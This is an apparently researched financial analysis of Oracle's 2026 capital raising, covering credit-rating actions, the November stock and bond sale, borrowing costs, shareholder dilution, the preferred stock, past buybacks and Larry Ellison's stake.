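S&P's case is weakest in its reliance on fiscal 2028. S&P said it could cut the rating again if Oracle failed to hold or reduce its ratio of debt to EBITDA, or if free cash flow was not positive in 2028. In October, Oracle said it expected positive free cash flow in the second half of that year. Oracle could meet that target and still miss S&P's condition if free cash flow for the full year was negative.

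### Moody's and Fitch

Moody's and Fitch did not cut their ratings as S&P had. When Oracle sold more notes on 2 November, Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating, two steps above junk, and kept its negative outlook. Fitch affirmed BBB, the equivalent rating, with a stable outlook.

Moody's kept its negative outlook on Oracle because of the scale of the company's AI spending, uncertainty about how it would pay for it, and its dependence on OpenAI. Moody's expected the AI buildout to cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). By its measure, Oracle's debt was more than four times EBITDA.

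Moody's put Oracle's free cash flow for the year to August at minus $35 billion. Oracle's own method would give about minus $29 billion. The dividends Oracle paid, about $6 billion, account for the difference, because Moody's usually subtracts them.

Fitch thought the November sale would meet most of Oracle's needs and did not expect the company to raise much more during its forecast period (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*).

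### The limit announced on 28 October

At its investor day on 28 October, Oracle said it would raise at most another $20 billion from investors through fiscal 2030, which ends in May 2030. Half would be equity and half debt. The $20 billion of stock it had sold over the summer did not count toward the limit.

Oracle gave investors several other targets:

- Capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028.
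- Free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029.
- Debt minus cash would be less than 3.5 times EBITDA in fiscal 2029, according to Now Finance's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*.
- Revenue would reach at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, up from $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

The cash flow target surprised analysts, who had expected free cash flow to be negative even in fiscal 2029, according to Dina (2026) in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*. Oracle's stock closed up 10.7% that day, at $144.54.

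The $20 billion limit excluded new debt that replaced old debt and applied only to money raised in the capital markets. Oracle could therefore still sign leases and use vendor financing, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later. If a chipmaker delivered $5 billion of chips and accepted payment over three years, Oracle would owe $5 billion without using any of the limit. Dina quoted Oracle as saying that it expected vendor financing, customers' own hardware and advance payments to reduce its "upfront cash requirements" until free cash flow turned positive.

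### The sale on 2 November

Oracle used the whole limit on the third trading day after announcing it. On the morning of Monday, 2 November, it filed to sell $10 billion of common stock and $10 billion of senior unsecured notes. That evening it priced 86.2 million shares at $116 each and five series of notes with coupons from 7.000% to 8.650%. It expected to receive about $19.9 billion after costs.

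Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, had called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". But the filings allowed Oracle to use the money for general corporate purposes, including capital expenditure, debt repayments, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). Oracle also agreed not to sell more stock for 60 days, with some exceptions.

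Ehsan criticized the speed of the sale, noting that it had used up a limit meant to last until 2030 and that the stock had fallen 17.5% since the day Oracle announced it. The table shows when the stock fell.

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | About $130.53 | |
| 28 October, limit announced | $144.54 | +10.7% |
| 29 October | About $139.55 | −3.5% |
| 30 October | $130.67 | −6.4% |
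| 2 November, sale announced | $119.22 | −8.8% |

More than half of the fall came before the filing. By Friday, the stock had lost almost all of its gain from the investor day. Some investors may have expected an early sale, but the filing can directly explain only the 8.8% fall on Monday.

That fall still took almost $35 billion off Oracle's market value, three and a half times the amount of stock on sale. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, saw the fall as a sign that investors were growing wary of cloud companies borrowing before their AI revenue arrived. Investors may also have worried about why Oracle needed the money so soon.

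A large stock sale can also pull down the market price, because investors who expect to buy millions of shares from the banks at about $116 have little reason to pay $130 on the open market. The offering price was $14.67 below Friday's close but only $3.22 below Monday's. Most of the 11.2% discount to Friday's close therefore came from the stock's fall on Monday, and buyers paid only 2.7% less than Monday's close.

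Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, could not see why the market was so alarmed. He said the sale seemed to be exactly what Oracle had previewed, Moadel reported. The total did match the $40 billion Oracle had forecast in June, since the company sold $20 billion of stock in the summer and raised another $20 billion in November. But the bonds came about two months earlier than the forecast had suggested.

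Oracle's stock was up about 6% the next morning, but this was weak evidence that investors had come to like the share sale. CoreWeave, which also rents out AI computing power, rose 7% the same morning, and Oracle's sale doesn't explain that rise. Oracle's stock was also below Friday's close.

### Interest rates in February and November

Oracle paid much more to borrow in November than in February. The table compares the notes it sold in each month. The spreads are in basis points and come from Ehsan.

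| Due | Spread in February | Spread in November | Coupon in November | Amount in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 95 | 240 | 7.000% | $2.0 billion |
| 2031 | 115 | 275 | 7.450% | $1.75 billion |
| 2033 | 130 | 305 | 7.850% | $2.25 billion |
| 2037 (2036 in February) | 145 | 310 | 8.000% | $2.5 billion |
| 2046 | 170 | 335 | 8.650% | $1.5 billion |

Treasury yields had risen since February, so Oracle would have paid more to borrow even if investors had considered it no riskier. For three of the maturities, the next table separates the effect of higher Treasury yields from the effect of greater perceived risk. It uses the February yield of 5.729% for the ten-year notes. The other rates are coupons, which can differ slightly from yields, so the figures are approximate.

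| Notes | Rate in February | Rate in November | Increase from Treasury yields | Increase from wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due 2029 | 4.550% | 7.000% | 1.00 points | 1.45 points |
| About ten years | 5.729% | 8.000% | 0.62 points | 1.65 points |
| Due 2046 | 6.550% | 8.650% | 0.45 points | 1.65 points |

Investors' view of Oracle therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the increase on the shortest notes and almost four-fifths on the longest. S&P's downgrade probably contributed, but Moody's and Fitch had not changed their ratings. The spread on Oracle's ten-year notes rose from 105 basis points in September 2025 to 145 in February 2026 and 310 in November.

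The average coupon on the November notes was about 7.8%, compared with about 5.8% on the fixed-rate notes from February. Interest on the new notes comes to about $777 million a year, about $162 million more than Oracle would have paid at February's spreads. Oracle's interest expense had already reached $1.4 billion in the summer quarter, up 55% from a year earlier, and the new notes add about $194 million a quarter.

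Oracle also borrowed for shorter periods in November than in February. About 40% of the February notes mature after 2036, including some due in 2066. None of the November notes mature after 2046, and 85% fall due by February 2037, including $6 billion by 2033. Oracle may not have wanted to pay such high rates for forty years, or investors may not have wanted to lend for so long.

### Why Oracle did not wait until January

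Oracle had enough cash in November to sell only stock and leave the bonds until January, as its June statement had implied. It did not publicly explain why it issued the debt earlier than it had forecast.

If S&P was right about the deficit, however, Oracle did need more money by the following spring. The calculation below assumes that the $42 billion deficit falls in fiscal 2027 and that Oracle replaces any debt that comes due with new debt. Oracle had run up $5.4 billion of the deficit by the end of August.

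| September 2026 to May 2027 | Without the November sale | With the November sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of August | $37.1 billion | $37.1 billion |
| Money raised in November | None | $19.9 billion |
| Remaining cash deficit | −$36.6 billion | −$36.6 billion |
| Dividends | About −$4.8 billion | About −$4.9 billion |
| Left at the end of May 2027 | −$4.3 billion | $15.5 billion |

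After the sale, Oracle would have $15.5 billion left at the end of fiscal 2027. If free cash flow were zero in fiscal 2028, dividends of about $6.5 billion would reduce that to $9 billion by May 2028. The money could therefore last until Oracle expects to fund its spending from its own cash flow, but $9 billion is a small reserve for a company spending up to $95 billion a year. A delay at a few large data centers, or a late payment from OpenAI, could use it up. Oracle could have more left if suppliers finance more of its purchases than S&P assumed.

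Oracle probably sold early so that it could tell investors it needed no more from them, and to avoid the risk of worse markets in January. It probably also wanted to avoid selling stock close to the end of its quarter on 30 November, which companies usually try not to do. None of these reasons explains why Oracle had to sell the notes at the same time as the stock, since either sale could have closed without the other.

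The equal split between debt and equity is easier to explain. In August, S&P expected Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA to peak just 0.1 below the level at which it could cut the rating again. Borrowing all $20 billion instead of half would have added $10 billion of debt. Even with EBITDA of $45 billion, that would have raised the ratio by about 0.2, twice the room Oracle had. S&P may already have included some of the borrowing in its forecast, since Oracle had announced the $40 billion total a month before the downgrade. But S&P had based its stable outlook partly on the possibility that Oracle would issue more equity.

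### How much of the money was debt

In February, Oracle planned to raise about half of the money by borrowing, but the share it actually borrowed changed during the year. The table shows the running total for 2026, before fees.

| Date | Debt | Equity | Total | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February, after the first notes and the preferred stock | $25 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion | 83% |
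| End of August, after the open-market stock sales | $25 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| 4 November, after the second notes and stock sale | $35 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion | 50% |

From February until the stock sales began in June, investors had to rely on Oracle's word that the rest of the equity would come. Lenders had provided five-sixths of the money raised so far, and Oracle could still reduce or cancel the stock sales meant to strengthen its balance sheet. Oracle completed the sales in full, then raised a further $20 billion in November, which brought the total to 40% above the top of its original range without changing the split between debt and equity.

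If a rating agency counted half of the preferred stock as debt, the three percentages would be 92%, 55% and 54%. The proportion of debt also depends on the period. In fiscal 2026, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, so 90% was debt. The $43 billion matches the September and February bond sales, so Oracle cannot have sold another large bond issue before June. In fiscal 2027, Oracle had raised $10 billion of debt and $30 billion of equity by November, so only 25% was debt. Over the two fiscal years together, 60% was debt.

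### After the November sale

On 20 November, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. It called the November sale its "final capital raise" and described itself as the first hyperscaler to be "fully funded for this investment cycle". It said the vendor financing it had described in October was in place, and that any further talks with suppliers would only give it more options. It added that reports to the contrary were wrong.

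That statement depends on Oracle's own forecasts and on suppliers and customers paying their share. The October limit is also a statement of intent, like Oracle's February comment about bonds. Oracle could raise more if its plans grew again, though going back on a second statement within a few months would probably make investors demand even better terms.

Investors who bought in November had lost money by 4 December, when Oracle's stock closed at $97.52, 16% below the offering price. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% that day, about one percentage point more than the 7.450% coupon on the 2031 notes it had sold a month earlier. At that yield, a new five-year note with the same coupon would be worth about 4% less than its face value. Selling early had so far worked out well for Oracle, because raising $10 billion at $97.52 a share would have taken about 103 million shares, 16 million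 more than it sold in November.

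## What the new shares mean for existing shareholders

Dilution can refer to several effects of a stock sale. Existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, may fall. If the company sells the stock for less than it is worth, the buyers gain at the existing shareholders' expense. A sale can have one of these effects without the others, and at Oracle the effects differed greatly in size.

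### A smaller percentage of the company

If a company with N shares issues n new ones, each existing shareholder's stake shrinks by n/(N + n) of its previous size. For example, if a company with 90 shares issues 10 more, someone with 9 shares goes from owning 10% of the company to owning 9%, a reduction of 10/(90 + 10), or one-tenth.

Oracle had 2,880.5 million common shares on 12 June 2026, according to the cover of its annual report. The table applies the formula to that number, using the estimate of 135 million shares for the open-market program and the fewest and most shares that the preferred stock can convert into in 2029. The last column shows how much of every $1 billion of profit belongs to someone who owns 1,000 shares, which was $347 before the new issues.

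| New shares | Number | Reduction in each holder's part | Part of $1 billion of profit for 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-market program | 135 million | 4.5% | $332 |
| Preferred stock, fewest shares | 25.0 million | 0.9% | $344 |
| Preferred stock, most shares | 31.2 million | 1.1% | $343 |
| February plan, fewest shares | 160 million | 5.3% | $329 |
| February plan, most shares | 166 million | 5.5% | $328 |
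| November stock sale, on its own | 86.2 million | 2.9% | $337 |
| February plan, most shares, plus November | 252 million | 8.1% | $319 |

The November sale has its own line because it was not part of the February plan. The open-market figure is the least certain. The reduction was 4.0% if Oracle sold 120 million shares and 4.9% if it sold 150 million.

A holder of 1,000 shares could have kept the same percentage of the company by buying about 47 more shares during the summer and 30 in November, for roughly $10,400 in total. After the preferred stock converts, the holder would need up to 11 more. Until then, preferred holders have almost no voting rights, so their stock does not reduce anyone's share of the votes.

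Oracle also issues stock to employees every year. These awards added 73 million shares in fiscal 2026, more than half as many as the open-market program did. Oracle puts the potential dilution from employee awards since June 2023 at 1.0% a year. The February plan diluted shareholders about as much as five or six years of employee awards at that rate.

### When a stock sale costs shareholders nothing

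Existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of Oracle after the sale of new shares, but their stock can be worth the same amount because the company gains the cash from the sale. At $148 a share, the estimated average price of the open-market sales, Oracle's 2,880.5 million existing shares were worth $426.3 billion. Selling another 135 million shares brought in $20 billion, making the company worth $446.3 billion. Divided among the new total of about 3,016 million shares, that is still $148 a share. Someone with 1,000 shares had $148,000 of stock both before and after the sale, apart from about $30 for commissions and other costs.

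This result depends on how well Oracle invests the money. If it spends the $20 billion on data centers that turn out to be worth $15 billion, each share loses $1.66 of value, and the holder of 1,000 shares loses $1,660. That loss comes from the bad investment, not the stock sale. If Oracle had borrowed the $20 billion and invested it equally badly, the holder would have lost slightly more, about $1,740, because no new shareholders would have shared the loss.

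The effect on existing shareholders also depends on whether $148 was a fair price. If Oracle was really worth $200 a share, selling at $148 cost existing shareholders about $2.33 a share. If it was worth $120, they gained about $1.25 a share from the buyers. The stock closed at $97.52 on 4 December, so people who bought in the summer paid far more than they would have a few months later. That does not prove $148 was too high at the time, since some of the bad news, such as the reports about OpenAI's revenue, came out after they bought.

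Whether existing shareholders gain or lose from the preferred stock will not be known until 2029. If the common stock is then at $97.52, Oracle will have received $5 billion in exchange for shares worth about $3.0 billion and $957 million in dividends, leaving existing shareholders about 30 cents a share ahead. At $250, the shares and dividends would be worth $7.2 billion, and existing shareholders would be about 70 cents a share behind. Neither per-share figure includes what Oracle earns on the $5 billion in the meantime.

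### What the November discount cost

In November Oracle sold stock below the market price, so some value passed to the buyers. EconoTimes reported an offering price $14.67 below the previous Friday's close, or about $1.26 billion across the whole sale. Oracle had about 3.02 billion shares before the sale and 3.10 billion after it, so the discount cost existing shareholders about $0.41 a share, or $410 for someone with 1,000 shares.

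That is probably an overestimate. It assumes that Friday's price was fair and that the discount caused all of Monday's fall. Measured against Monday's close of $119.22, the discount was only $3.22, which works out at 9 cents a share. The banks' fees and other costs added about 3 cents.

Oracle's stock fell $11.45 a share that Monday, and the discount accounts for at most $0.41 of that. The rest must have come from investors deciding Oracle was worth less, perhaps partly because it was selling stock at all.

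### How much extra profit the new shares require

New shares reduce earnings per share unless profit rises in proportion. For fiscal 2027, Oracle forecast adjusted earnings of $8.10 a share. To keep that figure unchanged, Oracle has to earn an extra $8.10 a year for each new share, or about $1.09 billion for the 135 million shares from the open-market program. That is an after-tax return of 5.5% on the $20 billion Oracle raised.

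The table compares this with borrowing the $20 billion at 5.8%, the average rate on February's fixed-rate notes. It applies Oracle's adjusted tax rate of 19.9% for fiscal 2026.

| | $20 billion of stock at $148 | $20 billion of bonds at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 135 million | None |
| Yearly interest before tax | None | $1.16 billion |
| Yearly interest after tax | None | $0.93 billion |
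| Extra yearly profit needed to keep $8.10 a share | $1.09 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Return needed on the $20 billion, after tax | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Earnings per share if the money earns nothing | $7.74 | $7.78 |

By this measure, stock cost only about $160 million a year more than debt, or 5 cents a share. The comparison also assumes that Oracle could have borrowed another $20 billion at February's rates, which is doubtful.

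The ranking depends on the measure of profit. The $8.10 leaves out several real costs, including employees' stock awards and restructuring. In the summer quarter, Oracle earned $1.92 a share on the adjusted measure and $1.56 under standard accounting rules. If that ratio held all year, standard earnings would be about $6.58 a share, and the new shares would need to bring in $0.89 billion, slightly less than the after-tax interest.

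Interest on the bonds stays the same whatever Oracle earns, while the new shareholders' part of the profit grows with earnings. If earnings doubled to $16.20 a share, the profit belonging to the 135 million new shares would be $2.19 billion a year, and the bonds would still cost $0.93 billion. If earnings fell below about $6.90 a share, the stock would cost less than the bonds. Existing shareholders who expect the AI contracts to succeed therefore have the most reason to regret the stock sale.

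Stock cost Oracle much less cash than debt. Dividends on 135 million shares cost $270 million a year, and Oracle could cut them in a crisis without defaulting.

The same calculation for November gives a similar result, but both kinds of funding cost more because Oracle's share price had fallen and its borrowing rate had risen. Oracle needs to earn $0.70 billion a year on the money from the 86.2 million shares, while interest on the $10 billion of notes sold alongside them costs about $0.62 billion a year after tax.

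### Whether the investments earn that much

Oracle does not publish the return on its AI data centers, but its results allow a rough estimate. Oracle reported adjusted operating income of $8.15 billion in the quarter to August 2026, up from $6.24 billion a year earlier. Annualized, the increase is $7.7 billion, or about $6.4 billion after tax at that quarter's adjusted rate of 16.9%. Oracle spent $75.7 billion on capital expenditure in the four quarters in between, so the return is about 8.4%.

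Some of the increase came from cutting sales and research costs. Without that part, the return is about 7%, still above the 5.5% that the open-market shares require. The estimate could be too low because much of the equipment was new and had not yet earned a full year's revenue, or too high because equipment bought earlier contributed to the growth and AI chips may lose value faster than Oracle assumes in its accounts.

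The money Oracle raised had little time to earn anything in the summer quarter. Oracle's profit of $4.68 billion for common shareholders came to $1.58 a share. Without the open-market sales, earnings per share would have been about $1.62, ignoring any interest Oracle earned on the cash. The effect was limited because the average new share was outstanding for only about 56 of the quarter's 92 days. From September, the new shares count in full.

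### How the preferred stock affects earnings per share

The preferred stock reduces earnings per share mainly through its dividend, which Oracle subtracts from its profit before dividing by the number of common shares. In the summer quarter, Oracle subtracted $81 million from net income of $4.76 billion. Over a full year, the $325 million dividend lowers earnings by about 10 cents a share. To make up for it, Oracle has to earn 6.5% after tax on the $5 billion it raised from the preferred stock, a higher return than either the common stock or the bonds require.

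Companies also report diluted earnings per share, which shows what earnings per share would be if people who could receive new shares already had them. For the preferred stock, Oracle uses the if-converted method, which assumes the stock has already become common shares. Oracle therefore adds the preferred dividend back to profit and adds the new shares to the share count. If this raises earnings per share, the preferred stock is "anti-dilutive", and Oracle leaves the conversion out.

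For the summer quarter the calculation goes as follows:

- Without conversion, $4,679 million of profit divided by 3,000 million diluted shares is $1.56 a share.
- With conversion, $4,760 million divided by about 3,031 million shares is $1.57 a share.

The diluted share count of 3,000 million excludes the shares the preferred stock will become, because including them would have raised diluted earnings per share. Oracle also left them out in fiscal 2026. It will keep leaving them out until it earns more than about $10.40 a share in a year, which is the preferred stock's yearly dividend divided by the 31.2 million shares it would become at a low share price. If the common stock is above $200.07, the preferred stock becomes only 25.0 million shares and the threshold is $13.

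A reader of Oracle's accounts could therefore easily miss that the company is due to issue up to 31.2 million shares in January 2029. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller percentage of the company, but earnings per share may rise by about 2 cents, because Oracle would save $325 million in dividends and would need only $253 million of profit to earn $8.10 on each new share.

### After years of buybacks

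For more than a decade, Oracle had been reducing its share count by buying back its own shares and retiring them, so that each remaining share represented a larger part of the company. Between May 2011 and May 2022, it spent roughly $150 billion on about 3.2 billion shares. The share count fell from about 5.07 billion to 2.67 billion, and would have fallen further if Oracle had not kept issuing stock to employees.

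Someone who held 1,000 shares throughout that period owned about 90% more of the company by the end. The 2026 issues, including the preferred stock at its maximum, reverse only about a tenth of the fall in the share count.

The prices also favored shareholders who stayed. Oracle sold about 221 million common shares for $30 billion in 2026. Buying back the same number had cost it between $10 billion and $11 billion, at an average of a little under $50 a share. But Oracle had borrowed heavily for the buybacks, as IFR noted, and paid interest on that debt for years. The debt also left it less room to borrow for data centers, which is one reason it later needed to sell stock.

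Oracle had almost stopped buying back shares before it began selling new ones. The table shows figures from Oracle's annual report for its last three fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Shares bought back | Cost | Common shares at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.6 million | $1.2 billion | 2,755 million |
| 2025 | 3.9 million | $600 million | 2,807 million |
| 2026 | 0.4 million | $93 million | 2,880 million |

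Oracle's share count was 2,713 million in May 2023. Over the next three years it rose by 167 million, although Oracle sold no common stock to the public in that time. The open-market program added fewer shares than that.

A change in how Oracle handled employees' taxes added to the increase. In fiscal 2024 it held back 17 million vesting shares, about a third of the total, and paid $2.0 billion of tax in cash, as Alphabet does. In fiscal 2026 it spent only $111 million on these taxes, so it was in effect already using new stock to save cash. If it had still held back a third, it would have issued about 15 million fewer shares and paid about $3 billion more in cash, assuming $200 a share.

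### Larry Ellison's stake

Ellison, Oracle's founder and chairman, gained more control from the buybacks than any other shareholder. IFR wrote that the buybacks had doubled his stake.

Ellison's current holding can be estimated from Oracle's annual report. Oracle valued the shares that outsiders owned at $346.8 billion, using the 28 November 2025 closing price of about $202, which works out to about 1.72 billion shares. Directors, executives and other insiders owned the remaining 1.16 billion, and nearly all of those were Ellison's.

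The table shows what percentage of Oracle 1.16 billion shares would represent at different times. It leaves out any changes in Ellison's own holding.

| Date | Oracle's common shares | Percentage that 1.16 billion shares represent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | About 5.07 billion | 22.9% |
| May 2022 | About 2.67 billion | 43.5% |
| June 2026 | 2.88 billion | 40.3% |
| After the open-market sales | 3.02 billion | 38.5% |
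| After the November sale | 3.10 billion | 37.4% |
| After the preferred stock converts, at most | 3.13 billion | 37.0% |

The new stock lowers Ellison's stake by about three percentage points, far less than the roughly twenty that the buybacks added. With more than a third of the votes, he would still be very hard to outvote. He also bore much of the cost of issuing stock. The November discount of up to $0.41 a share cost him as much as $470 million on his 1.16 billion shares.

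In September 2026 Ellison canceled a plan to sell $7.5 billion of his Oracle stock, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Oracle Stock Fell as Ellison's $7.5bn Share-Sale U-Turn Backfires*. At $145 a share, he would have sold about 52 million shares and reduced his stake by 1.7 percentage points, almost as much as the open-market program did. But the sale would not have diluted other shareholders, because it would have created no new shares. Oracle's stock fell as much as 4.5% on 14 September. Holloway linked the fall to the canceled sale, although investors were also worried about a rise in interest rates.

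### Whether the dilution was acceptable

Some of the warmest praise for the stock sales came from debt investors. Tom Murphy, who leads investment-grade credit at Columbia Threadneedle Investments, told IFR in February that the fundraising was a positive step and gave Oracle "a runway for the year". The new equity made bondholders' investments safer and cost them nothing, so their approval is weak evidence that shareholders got a good deal.

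Rob Oliver of Baird defended the November sale, and his view is better evidence because his work concerns the stock. Moadel found investors divided over whether the money had removed obstacles for Oracle or put it under more pressure.

IFR itself was more worried about shareholders, warning in February that each further fall in Oracle's share price would bring "additional dilution to its suffering investor base". IFR was right. Raising $20 billion at $148 a share reduced each existing holder's stake by 4.5%. The reduction would have been 5.6% at November's price of $116 and 6.6% at $97.52. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities had raised the same concern in June.

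Dilution alone accounts for very little of shareholders' losses. Someone with 1,000 shares had $164,580 of Oracle stock on 30 January, the last trading day before the announcement, and $97,520 on 4 December. The November discount accounts for at most $410 of that $67,060 loss, and the costs of all three equity sales account for about $80 more. The critics have a stronger case if the stock sales also led investors to think less of Oracle's business, but the share price alone is not enough to distinguish that effect from investors' worries about OpenAI, debt and the cost of the data centers.
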